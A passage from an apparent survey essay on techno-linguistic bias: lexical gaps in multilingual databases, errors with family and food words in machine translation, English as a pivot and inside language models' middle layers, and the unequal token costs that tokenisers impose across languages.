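A database that can represent such words may not do so in practice. BabelNet could store the eight Chinese cousin words correctly, but Giunchiglia and colleagues found that it linked most of them to the English "cousin" and left the others without a link. As of early 2023, the second Open Multilingual Wordnet had not released any content of its own.

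As with the PaLM models, counting failures instead of successes can reverse the order of the bias scores, giving about 0.18 for the second Open Multilingual Wordnet and 0.15 for the first. The second version covers every language in the test better than the first covers English.

The test items may also exaggerate the problem, because Giunchiglia and colleagues chose domains and languages to amplify differences between vocabularies. They acknowledge that mathematical terms or more European languages would have given more uniform results. Difficult items are appropriate for finding out whether a design can represent a distinction at all, because easy words would not reveal the limit. But the 55.4 per cent does not mean that the first Open Multilingual Wordnet fails on almost half of ordinary vocabulary. The test shows which designs fail and why, but gives little evidence of how often users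 run into the failure. The problem is still more than a curiosity, because it affects common words such as "rice", "brother" and "cousin".

### The Universal Knowledge Core

Giunchiglia and Bella helped build the Universal Knowledge Core (UKC), a database meant to solve these problems and maintained by the University of Trento. Its upper layer contains concepts that languages share, arranged from broad to narrow. Its lower layer contains a separate dictionary for each language, with words linked to those concepts.

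In the UKC, the French *riz* and Italian *riso* link to the concept "rice". The Swahili *mchele* and Japanese *kome* link to "uncooked rice", a narrower concept below it. The Swahili dictionary also has an explicit gap at "rice", which records that no such word exists. A blank could also mean that nobody had entered the word yet. A translation program that consulted the UKC could therefore detect that "rice" needs special treatment in Swahili and that the candidates are *mchele* and *wali* (cooked rice).

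A word can be a correct translation of another without the reverse being true. The Chinese *tángmèi*, a younger female cousin on the father's side, can be translated as "cousin" with some loss of detail. Translating "cousin" as *tángmèi* adds a relative age, a sex and a side of the family that the English writer may not have meant.

The UKC keeps some concepts in the lower layer. For example, it stores the Japanese word for raw brown rice as a local concept in the Japanese dictionary and connects it to the shared layer through a broader concept. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (2024) gives another example, an Arabic word for halal beef. Editors can later move a local concept into the shared layer and then mark a gap in each language that has no word for it. Bella and colleagues defend local concepts by arguing that no single hierarchy could accommodate the ideas of every society.

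Most of the recorded gaps come from one project on family words. Khishigsuren and colleagues combined the anthropologist George Peter Murdock's data on how languages divide up the family with words from Wiktionary and native speakers, then inferred gaps by rule. For example, they marked a concept as a gap if a language had neither a word for it nor one for the next broader concept. They found 37,370 gaps in 699 languages. When native speakers checked the gaps inferred from Wiktionary in eight languages, 99.7 per cent were right, but the method had missed about 15 per cent of the real ones. One false gap arose because Wiktionary did not list the Hungarian word for "grandparent".

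The UKC can represent untranslatable words in any domain, but in early 2024 more than 38,000 of its roughly 39,000 gaps concerned family words. Its builders had begun work on food and colour terms.

The UKC represented every link in every language on the coverage test, so its bias was zero. This result is less impressive because the builders of the UKC also designed the test. The test scored databases on their ability to add meanings from any language, match equivalents, connect broader and narrower words, and mark gaps, all of which the UKC was built to do. Bella and colleagues themselves describe the zero as expected. If the test had not counted the 389 links for gaps, BabelNet would also have covered 100 per cent.

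The authorship does not make the result wrong. Giunchiglia and colleagues published the full list of words and gaps, and anyone can see from the design of the first Open Multilingual Wordnet that it has no place for a word meaning uncooked rice. Jung and colleagues, from outside the Trento group, also conclude that the Open Multilingual Wordnet and BabelNet omit many language-specific words or attach them to loose equivalents.

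The UKC covers languages very unequally. In early 2024 it had about 1.9 million words from more than 2,100 languages, but only about 150 of its dictionaries (7 per cent) had more than 1,000 words, while those of major European languages had more than 50,000. Someone looking up a word in one of the small dictionaries will usually find nothing, and the zero bias score does not capture this. The UKC's shared concepts also started from the English WordNet, and Bella and colleagues acknowledge that these concepts still reflect an Anglo-Saxon view of the world.

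### The same failure in translation

A translation program can make the same mistake without a lexical database. Khishigsuren and colleagues trace the "brother" error to word frequency. Hungarian writers usually specify whether a brother is older or younger, so a translator's training examples contain mostly *bátyám* and *öcsém* ("my younger brother"), and few cases of *fiútestvér*, which means a brother of any age. The system then picks the more frequent word even when the rest of the sentence shows that the brother is younger. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the output because they could not inspect how Google Translate made its choice.

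The Korean translation was worse because Google Translate chose *hyeong*, which means a male speaker's elder brother and so also implied that the writer was a man. Only the Russian translation was correct, because Russian has a general word for "brother".

Google Translate made the same kind of error when it translated "This rice is tasty" into Swahili as "Mchele huu ni kitamu", which means that the raw rice is tasty. *Wali* (cooked rice) would have been the natural choice, since people seldom praise the taste of raw rice.

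Sometimes a broader word avoids the error. In Hungarian, *testvér* ("sibling") would omit the brother's sex but add nothing false. Mongolian has no such word, so a translator must choose between "elder brother" and "younger brother". In this sentence, "three years younger" shows which is correct, but "My brother is a doctor" would give no clue. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that resolving an ambiguity without evidence adds information missing from the original, but that several translations can be equally acceptable when the target language forces a choice. On this view, "My elder brother is a doctor" would be a permissible guess in Mongolian, but calling a brother who is three years younger an elder brother would still be an error.

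A program could also ask the user what they mean. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models seldom do this, and that they often recognise an ambiguous question but answer it anyway. The study tested question answering, so it does not show how often translation programs would ask.

### Whether newer models still make these errors

Language models still make many errors with family words in recent tests that ask them to write texts rather than translate the "brother" sentence. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The instructions were in English and named one of 25 relatives exactly, such as "father's elder brother", which is *tau* in Hindi.

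GLM-5.1 used an accepted word in 72 per cent of its messages, Kimi-K2.6 in 49 per cent, Sarvam-M in 40 per cent, GPT-OSS-120B in 35 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B in 24 per cent. The instructions stated the relationship, so the models did not have to infer it.

Two of the models did much better when they could choose the word from four options. On the same relationships, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91 per cent with options and 36 per cent without, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 78 and 24 per cent. The high scores do not prove that the models knew the words well, because recognising a word is easier than producing it and the wrong options were not close alternatives. A multiple-choice test may therefore hide the problem.

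Some messages failed because the scoring program accepted only exact spellings in the right script, whatever the meaning, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its Korean messages without any Korean letters. However, 52 per cent of all failed messages contained another family word from the researchers' list. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, used the Hindi word for a father's mother when the message was for a mother's mother.

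Across the five models, accuracy was 43 percentage points higher for Hindi words for relatives on the father's side than for the matching words for the mother's side. This would fit the frequency explanation if the father's-side words are more common in the training text, but Pardasani and Singh could not see that text and make no claim about the cause. The gap ranged from 3 points for GLM-5.1 to 90 for GPT-OSS-120B, so a stronger model can largely avoid it.

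Commercial models made similar errors in Urdu. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (Adeeba, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collected 93 stories written by GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 in November 2025. A small share of the errors contradicted the story's context, and misused family words were the most common kind of contradiction. In a story about a visit to the mother's family, DeepSeek used the word for a father's mother for the grandmother. Adeeba and colleagues suspect that the models work from English meanings such as "grandmother" and then pick the most frequent Urdu word. The errors fit this explanation, but the study did not test it against others.

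These tests show that widely used models still made errors with family words in 2026, and that some models made them several times as often as others on the same task. The tests leave out the strongest models of late 2026, and none of them gives an error rate for ordinary translation.

Language models may already contain some of the information needed to detect words that have no counterpart in another language. Jung and colleagues studied words for emotions in Korean and English, using small models trained on those two languages. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. The researchers used these lists to measure the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Words without a single-word translation tended to have more distant neighbours, and a simple classifier using this distance found 18 of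 19 such words in Korean and 26 of 27 in English. It also wrongly flagged other words, so it would be more useful for producing a list for people to check than for correcting translations by itself.

A database of gaps might help too. Khishigsuren and colleagues proposed using theirs to improve machine translation, but their experiment used it only to evaluate Google Translate. In a small pilot, Pardasani and Singh gave a language model access to a table of family words, and it produced the right Hindi word for a father's elder brother and the right Korean word for a mother's mother. It had failed to produce either word without the table. They acknowledge that two examples cannot establish that the method works.

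### Whether a paraphrase is enough

A lexical gap does not prevent people from having or sharing an idea, because they can paraphrase the missing word. English speakers can say "father's elder brother". A gap is therefore not harmful in itself, and a sceptic may say that gaps do not matter much. The definition of linguistic diversity already allows for paraphrase, since it concerns whether a language can express an idea concisely.

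But the errors in this section occurred because the systems did not paraphrase. The ordinary word *öcsém* would have made the Hungarian sentence true, and *wali* would have corrected the Swahili one. The availability of a good wording does not help a reader who receives a bad one and cannot read the original.

Readers also care how a translator handles a word with no counterpart. *Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write 2,600 Spanish and Japanese sentences that are hard to translate, along with seven English versions of each. One was an ordinary translation, and the others used methods such as paraphrasing, keeping the foreign word or adding an explanation. Bilingual readers ranked the seven versions for a sample of the sentences. On average they preferred the one with an added explanation, but when one language was more specific than the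 other, they ranked a list of the possible meanings highest. Explanations were less popular when readers imagined watching a film, where a long subtitle would be a nuisance.

All these translations were into English, so the study does not cover the harder direction, from a general English word into a language that requires a more specific one. Someone translating "brother" into Mongolian without knowing whether he is older or younger can write "elder or younger brother". This is clumsy but not false, and a program could do the same.

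## English as the middle step in translation and in language models

Lexical databases that match words through English meanings lose distinctions that English lacks, and translation programs can lose them in the same way. In pivot translation, a program translates between two languages through a third, usually English. To translate French into Italian, for example, it first translates the French into English and then the English into Italian.

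### Why translators pass through English

Bella and colleagues give two reasons for translating through English. Translation programs learn from sentences that exist in both languages, and these are scarce for pairs that do not include English. Going through English also requires fewer models. With one model per pair, N languages need N(N − 1)/2 models, but only N − 1 if translation goes through English. For 250 languages, that is 31,125 models compared with 249.

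Their example of what goes wrong is a French sentence meaning that the writer's female cousin married a tall man. French and Italian have separate words for a female cousin (*cousine*, *cugina*) and a male one (*cousin*, *cugino*), but English does not. The first step correctly translates *ma cousine* as "my cousin". The second step has only the English to work from and produces the masculine Italian word, so the Italian reader reads that a male cousin married a tall man.

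Testing each step separately might not reveal the error, since "my cousin" is good English and *cugino* is a possible translation of "cousin". More English–Italian training data would not solve the problem, because the English sentence no longer indicates the cousin's sex. Translating through English should also lose the distinction between the French *tu* and *vous*, the familiar and polite words for "you", which Italian also makes.

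Here the translated text adapts to the default of the privileged language, though the speaker does not. French and Italian share a distinction that disappears in the translation only because English lacks it. The harm is to accuracy, because the Italian sentence is false.

Pivoting through English is probably less common than it was. A single large language model, such as the one behind Google Translate, can translate between any of the languages in its training data, so pivoting is no longer much needed to keep down the number of models. Direct training data is still scarce for most pairs, though, and there is little public information about which pairs the commercial services still translate through English. Bella and colleagues still listed the practice among the faults of machine translation in 2024.

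AI agents now also work through English, in visible steps. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested agents built on four models, which translated tasks into English, planned in English and then answered. When the researchers removed the translation tool and compared runs of matched length, the agents behaved less consistently across languages. The drop was larger for the models that had used English more, and was not reliable for the one that had used it least. Working through English therefore has a benefit, although an agent that behaves consistently may still be wrong. Users cannot easily prevent this use of English. When the researchers told agents to reason in the language of the task, compliance was below 1 per cent in two models.

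### How researchers read a model's middle layers

A language model that translates directly has no separate English step, but researchers have looked for one inside it. The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, then adjusts that list in a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer draws on the lists for all the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list by a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token t a score, z(t). The probability that t comes next is e^z(t) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary.

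The lists have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can take one from the middle of the model and multiply it by the table as if it were the final one. This technique, the logit lens, shows which word the model would produce without the remaining layers.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower") without one. In other prompts, the model had to repeat a word or fill in the missing word in a definition. The researchers chose words that Llama-2 stores as a single token in both Chinese and English, so that they could read each version's probability directly. They also ran the tests in German, French and Russian.

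In the largest version of Llama-2, which has 80 layers, the lens showed almost no preference among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, it gave the highest probability to the English version of the correct word, such as "flower". The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers. When the model only had to repeat a word, the English phase was weaker, and in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose at the same time as that of the English one.

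Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers of Llama-2 represent abstract concepts, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because the model saw so much English in training. They stopped short of concluding that the model translates into English and back, because they also measured how much of each list bears on the choice of the next token. In the middle layers this share was low, around 20 per cent on their scale, and it rose to about 30 per cent as the Chinese word took over. The logit lens therefore misses much of what the middle layers contain.

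Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences and found more reliance on English. They had four open models write 720 sentences each, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared when they decoded the inner layers. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but *du* and *le* did not. In Llama-3.1 and Aya-23 generally, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and articles seldom did.

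For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71 per cent in Gemma-2, 69 per cent in Mixtral, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1 and 41 per cent in Aya-23, which has the widest range of languages in its training data. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because Dutch and French share some spellings with English, such as the Dutch *water*, and the lens cannot show which language those words are in.

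Schut and colleagues also changed the models' output with a "steering vector", the difference between the inner lists for two contrasting ideas, such as love and hate. Adding the vector while the model writes pushes the text towards one of the ideas. Vectors computed from English sentences steered French, German, Dutch and Mandarin output better than vectors computed from those languages. Schut and colleagues argue that all the vectors would work about equally well if the inner space were neutral. But English vectors could steer better even in a neutral space, because the model has seen more English sentences and may represent them more precisely.

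### A working language or a shared space

These results may mean that the model works mainly in English, in effect translating a prompt from another language into English, processing it and translating the result back. Schut and colleagues lean towards this reading. Wendler and colleagues lean towards the view that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no one language, in a space closer to English than to other languages.

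Word order can help test whether a model composes an English sentence and then translates it. To translate the German for "the red apple" into French, a model must produce the noun before the adjective (*pomme rouge*), whereas an English sentence would have "red" first. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), the logit lens showed "apple" in the middle layers of Llama 3 at the point where French needs the noun. This is hard to explain if the model first composes an English sentence.

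The same researchers copied inner lists from one prompt into another. One prompt asked for "green car" in French and the other for "red chair" in Dutch. Unchanged, the first prompt produced *voiture* ("car"), because the French noun comes first. When they copied in the list from the Dutch prompt at layer 14, the next word became *verte*, French for "green", so only the Dutch word order had carried over. At layer 17 the result was *groene*, Dutch for "green", and at layer 19 it was *rode*, Dutch for "red". The word-order effect was modest on average, but its position was consistent enough to suggest that order, language and meaning are partly separate inside the model. The small model mGPT, whose training text had no dominant language, showed no sign of English in its middle layers.

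A shared space can also form without any English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the share of English from 90 to 20 per cent. They trained another model on equal parts of the other four languages. They broke down each model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular content, and scored each feature from 0, if it responded to only one language, to 1, if it responded equally to all.

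In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the output. The model without English followed the same curve. English still had an effect, since the overlap between language-specific features and English features grew from 77 to 84 per cent as the share of English rose. These models had at most about 178 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than current commercial models have. The one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 showed the same pattern.

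How much English a model appears to use internally also depends on the method used to measure it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied different methods to the same inner states of up to 12 models, including the logit lens and a method that ignores output words and compares each state with the typical states for each language to find the closest match. In models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1, the logit lens showed a strong English signal in layers where the other method already indicated the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which method was right because there is no independent record of a model's "inner language" to check them against.

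Both methods miss something, and the logit lens may exaggerate English because it detects only what is easy to turn into an output word. Still, its results vary with training in a sensible way. In Bayazit and colleagues' translation tests, English competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. In *OpenSeal* (2026), a model trained only on texts paired with their translations showed more English in its middle layers than one trained on ordinary multilingual text. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese.

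Some findings suggest a stronger role for English. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked a model's translation from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The probability of English function words such as "the" peaked at 0.47 in layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Experiments that altered the model's internal states pointed to the same layers. The researchers conclude that the model defaults to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script before it settles on the target language. However, the source text was in English, so some of this signal may come from the prompt.

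Neither reading explains the Swahili results well. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the words decoded for matching English and Swahili prompts in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, grew further apart in deeper layers. A model may need a lot of training text in a language before it represents that language in the shared space at all, and a small model has less capacity to build such a space.

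On balance, the evidence supports a shared space that leans towards whichever language dominated the training text. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) notes that this language is usually English. For models such as Llama-2, the two readings may differ little in practice.

Neither reading implies that a language model loses information the way pivot translation does. In French–English–Italian translation, the second step never receives the French sentence, but every layer of a language model can draw on the lists for the original French words. A model could therefore pass through something close to "cousin" in its middle layers and still write *cugina*. These experiments do not show whether it would, because Wendler and colleagues deliberately chose words with a direct English equivalent, which excludes the words most at risk. Testing *cousine*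 or *mchele* (Swahili for uncooked rice) in the middle layers would reveal more about techno-linguistic bias than another test of "flower".

### English influence in what models write

More direct evidence comes from text produced by models. Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux (2024) examined language errors in French and Dutch texts by GPT-4 and two smaller models. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* reports that 16 per cent of the errors showed clear English influence. This is a share of the errors, not a measure of how often they occurred. GPT-4 is several generations old, and French and Dutch are well resourced, so the figure may not apply to newer models or other languages.

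These errors clearly show text taking on English patterns. Their effect on accuracy is less clear, because an English-sounding construction can be incorrect French and readers would usually still get the right meaning from it.

Specialist terms carry a greater risk. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* warns that models may invent terms by translating English ones literally, or may prefer terms built on the English pattern to the established ones. It presents this as an expected result of English-heavy training and does not measure it. The studies it reviews do not settle the question. One found that several models made up German terms, but the review does not report whether those terms were modelled on English. Another found that ChatGPT-4 translated terms between Croatian and English correctly only about 70 per cent of the time. The rate was about the same in both directions,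 which suggests that matching specialist terms is difficult in general.

Literal translation is also a normal way to form words. The French *gratte-ciel*, a close copy of "skyscraper", is an accepted word. A literal term does harm when it replaces an established one, because a reader who looks it up may find nothing or mistake it for a different concept. For an engineer or a patient, that inaccuracy would be more serious than an awkward sentence.

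Sometimes the output is in the wrong language. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) classified errors in the comments that models write to explain computer code. Among the languages tested, models were most likely to use the wrong language when the comment should have been in Dutch. The researchers suspect this is because Dutch is similar to English and shares much of its vocabulary. If they are right, this interference most affects languages close to English, which tend to be better served in other respects.

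The largest increase in errors outside English came instead from errors of meaning, especially invented content, which reduce accuracy whether or not English is involved. A study of clinical text in Japanese, reviewed in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), found grammatical mistakes, characters from the wrong writing system and expressions in the wrong language. A study of English in the same review found that machine-written text had fewer grammatical errors than human writing. This difference is consistent with the accuracy gap, but the gap cannot be measured from two studies of different kinds of text.

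### Thinner vocabulary and fewer word forms

Machine translation can also make a language less varied, even when every sentence is correct. Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2021) compared machine-translated texts with original texts in the same language. According to Bella and colleagues, the comparison covered richness of vocabulary and complexity of grammar, adjusted for text length. The translated texts had a narrower range of word forms, with fewer of the forms that mark number and gender on nouns. The loss was greatest in languages with many such forms.

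A common measure of this kind is the type–token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. An original text of 1,000 words that uses 400 different words has a ratio of 0.40. A translation of the same length that uses 350 has a ratio of 0.35. Words repeat more often as a text grows, so a long text has a lower ratio than a short one by the same writer, and researchers have to adjust for length.

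Translating through English would remove some number and gender forms because English has few of them. When French *cousine* becomes English *cousin* and then Italian *cugino*, for example, the Italian text loses a feminine form. But translation programs also favour the most probable word, which alone would reduce the variety of vocabulary in any language, including English. Comparing source languages could separate the two causes. If direct translations from Spanish into French lost as many forms as translations from English into French, the source language would not explain the loss.

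The closest comparison comes from a 2023 study of chatbots, covered by *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, in which people's answers to questions were shorter than the chatbots' but used a larger vocabulary. The difference was greater in Chinese than in English. Because it also appeared in English, a general tendency to use common words explains at least part of the chatbots' smaller vocabulary. The greater difference in Chinese is consistent with an additional disadvantage for languages other than English. The study covers only two languages and an early generation of chatbots, and it examines answers rather than translations.

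Most of this loss affects only style. A reader who meets the same common adjective five times still gets the right information, and some readers prefer plain wording. The loss affects accuracy when the missing form carries meaning, as the feminine ending of *cugina* does, or when a specialist needs a rare term and the program supplies a common near-synonym. The loss may also build up over time. Bella and colleagues point out that text collected automatically from Wikipedia can contain machine translations, so a later system may learn a language partly from the less varied text that an earlier one produced.

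## How text is cut into tokens and what that costs each language

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a sample of text before they train the model, and they seldom change it afterwards. If the sample contains little Odia, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, the tokeniser cuts Odia sentences into many short tokens. Companies charge by the token and limit the number of tokens in a request, so the same request can cost several times as much in Odia as in English and use up more of the limit.

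### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, a method borrowed from data compression. Many include all 256 possible byte values in the vocabulary so that they can handle characters that never appeared in the sample (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026, *TokSuite*). The method then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the joined pair as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full.

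Suppose the sample contains "then" five times, "than" three times, "hen" twice and the Hindi greeting नमस्ते (*namaste*) once. The vocabulary has room for the 256 bytes and three more tokens.

1. The most frequent pair is "t" and "h", which occurs eight times. The new token is "th".
2. Next comes "e" and "n", which occurs seven times. The new token is "en".
3. The pair "th" and "en" now occurs five times. The new token is "then".

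The vocabulary is now full. "Then" takes one token, "hen" takes two ("h" and "en"), "than" takes three ("th", "a" and "n"), and नमस्ते takes 18, one for each byte. If there were room for a fourth new token, the method would join the two bytes that begin four of the six characters in नमस्ते. That would reduce the word to 14 tokens, but a Hindi reader would not recognise the new token as a letter or part of one.

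Real vocabularies have 100,000 tokens or more, and many of them come from widely used languages. A rare language is still at a disadvantage, as नमस्ते was in the example, because each new token is made from the most frequent pair in the whole sample. Shani and colleagues note that shared vocabularies tend to give languages in Latin script long, informative tokens but split many other scripts into short fragments, some containing only part of a character.

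### Bytes and tokens

Hindi starts at a disadvantage to English because of UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, which uses one to four bytes per character. According to *MYTE* (2024), UTF-8's designers gave the one-byte codes to the basic Latin letters because communication standards developed gradually. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three bytes per character, as Chinese does, and Arabic takes two. "Hello" therefore takes five bytes in English, 10 in Arabic (مرحبا), six in Chinese (你好) and 18 in Hindi (नमस्ते).

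The Chinese greeting is short because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter. To allow for this, researchers compare translations of the same text. The byte premium is the number of bytes a language needs divided by the number English needs for the same content. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) calculated it for 1,155 languages. In *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026), the premium was 2.59 for Hindi and 0.94 for Chinese, so Chinese text took slightly fewer bytes than English.

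The byte premium depends on the language and the encoding, while the number of tokens also depends on the vocabulary. The two are related as follows:

token ratio = byte premium × (English bytes per token ÷ the other language's bytes per token)

English averages about 4.9 bytes per token on widely used tokenisers. If a tokeniser leaves Hindi entirely in single bytes, Hindi's byte premium of 2.59 becomes a token ratio of 2.59 × 4.9, or about 12.7. If it packs eight bytes of Hindi, a little under three characters, into an average token, the ratio falls to about 1.6. A low byte premium does not guarantee a low token ratio, since the Chinese sentences needed 0.94 times as many bytes as English but 1.71 times as many tokens. When the text was turned into images, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi all needed fewer image segments than English, so which language is at a disadvantage depends on how a system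 represents text.

### Token ratios in 2026

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia and colleagues, 2023) extended an earlier comparison of English and Japanese to 21 more languages and examined the resulting price differences. Developers have since enlarged their tokenizers' vocabularies, and the gap has narrowed for many languages.

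*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared professional translations of the same English news articles. The table shows how many tokens each language needed for every English token.

| Language | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Mistral | OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.56 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
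| Arabic | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Hindi | 2.90 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 1.84 | 1.61 | 4.56 |
| Tahitian | 2.36 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 2.34 |
| Khmer | 6.46 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 14.32 | 3.24 | 6.27 |

The median across the 124 languages and varieties tested was between 1.69 and 2.15 tokens for every English token, depending on the tokeniser. Tahitian uses Latin letters and still needs more than twice as many tokens as English, so the script is only part of the explanation. The count also depends heavily on the developer. For the same sentences, Khmer's token count relative to English was almost six times as high with Mistral's tokeniser as with Google's.

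Progress has also been uneven. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tested 25 Indian language and script combinations. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's vocabulary doubled to 200,000 tokens, and the ratio fell from 4.78 to 1.57 for Hindi and from 12.48 to 5.01 for Odia. For Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki, it rose from 12.76 to 13.72. Splitting a three-byte script into single bytes gives a similar ratio, which suggests that the larger vocabulary contains almost nothing useful for Santali.

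The ratio can also fall without a language's own text taking fewer tokens. The per-character measurements in *M-GATE* show the ratio for Khmer dropping from 4.7 with Claude 4.5 and 4.6 to 3.5 with Claude 4.7 and 4.8. But the newer tokeniser cuts English into pieces of 3.1 characters instead of 4.2. Dividing these figures by the ratios gives about 0.89 Khmer characters per token in both cases. Khmer text therefore takes about as many tokens as before, and the ratio fell only because English text takes more.

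### How much of the difference comes from the language itself

A language might need more tokens because of its grammar or spelling, whatever the tokeniser's vocabulary. Sanskrit is a good test because it packs a lot into each word, which could reduce the number of tokens it needs. Its endings mark case, number and tense, and writers join several words into long compounds. Sharma (2026), in *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens*, compared 1,012 sentences in Sanskrit and English. The Sanskrit versions had 16,975 words and the English ones 21,901, but Sanskrit needed between 1.77 and 2.19 times as many tokens as English on three tokenisers with large vocabularies, and 7.86 times as many on the tokeniser of the much older GPT-2.

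Sharma counts tokens per proposition, using a translated sentence as a proxy for a unit of meaning. Many studies instead count tokens per word, which would have exaggerated Sanskrit's disadvantage because Sanskrit uses fewer words for the same content. Per word, Sanskrit appeared to need at least 60 per cent more tokens than Hindi, but for the same content the difference was between 6 and 35 per cent.

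To separate the effect of the language from that of the tokeniser's vocabulary, Sharma built new tokenisers from Sanskrit text transliterated into Latin script. With 64,000 tokens, the Sanskrit version of a set of modern prose texts took 11 per cent fewer tokens than the English version did on GPT-4o's tokeniser. This comparison favoured Sanskrit, because only the Sanskrit tokeniser was trained on this kind of text. When Sharma built an English tokeniser of the same size from the English side of the same collection, Sanskrit needed 3.5 per cent more tokens than English on the modern prose and 14 per cent more on the original 1,012 sentences.

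When GPT-4o's tokeniser was used for both languages, Sanskrit needed 84 per cent more tokens for the same prose. Most of its disadvantage therefore comes from sharing a vocabulary built mainly around other languages, and little comes from Sanskrit itself. This supports the part of the definition of techno-linguistic bias that concerns design, although a developer of a model for 100 languages cannot give each one a full vocabulary.

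### What the extra tokens cost

The most direct cost is money. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical customer-support chatbot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 89,100 in Hindi, 102,800 in Marathi and 283,600 in Odia. They assumed that every part of the chat was in the customer's language. Long fixed instructions in English would narrow the gap. The choice of model can affect the bill more than the language does. On Sarvam 105B, an Indian model with a vocabulary designed for Indian languages, the Odia chats would cost about 5,100 rupees, less than a tenth of the English bill on GPT-4o. The estimate does not cover the quality of the answers.

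Businesses and programmers who build on a model pay these bills, so most chatbot users never see them. With GPT-4's tokeniser, a developer could have saved a great deal by asking users to type South Asian languages in Latin letters, because the same text needed between a quarter and about half as many tokens that way as in its native script. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the two scripts need roughly the same number of tokens for most of the languages, and with Sarvam 105B's, the native script usually needs fewer.

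A higher token count also reduces how much text a model can take in at once. If a language needs P times as many tokens as English, a fixed token limit holds 1/P as much content. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, so 128,000 tokens of Bengali hold about as much content as 82,000 tokens of English. On the tokenisers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B the ratio was 4.5, which reduces the English equivalent to about 28,000 tokens.

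In long conversations, the two costs can combine. Many programs send the whole conversation to the model again at each turn, and Google doubles the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro's input once a request passes 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a conversation that grew by the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn. The French version crossed the threshold at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French needed only 1.41 times as many tokens. Many services can store the earlier conversation and charge less for it, which would reduce the difference.

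Answers also take longer. A model writes one token at a time, so at the same speed an answer with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long.

The last disadvantage arises in training, where developers usually set the budget in tokens. If they allot ten billion tokens to each language, a language that needs twice as many tokens as English for the same text gets only half as much content. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That budget covered 471 gigabytes of text with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2 but only 100 gigabytes when each byte was a token. A tokeniser can therefore produce what looks like a shortage of data, which is why some experiments equalise the amount of content in each language.

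### Whether more tokens mean worse answers

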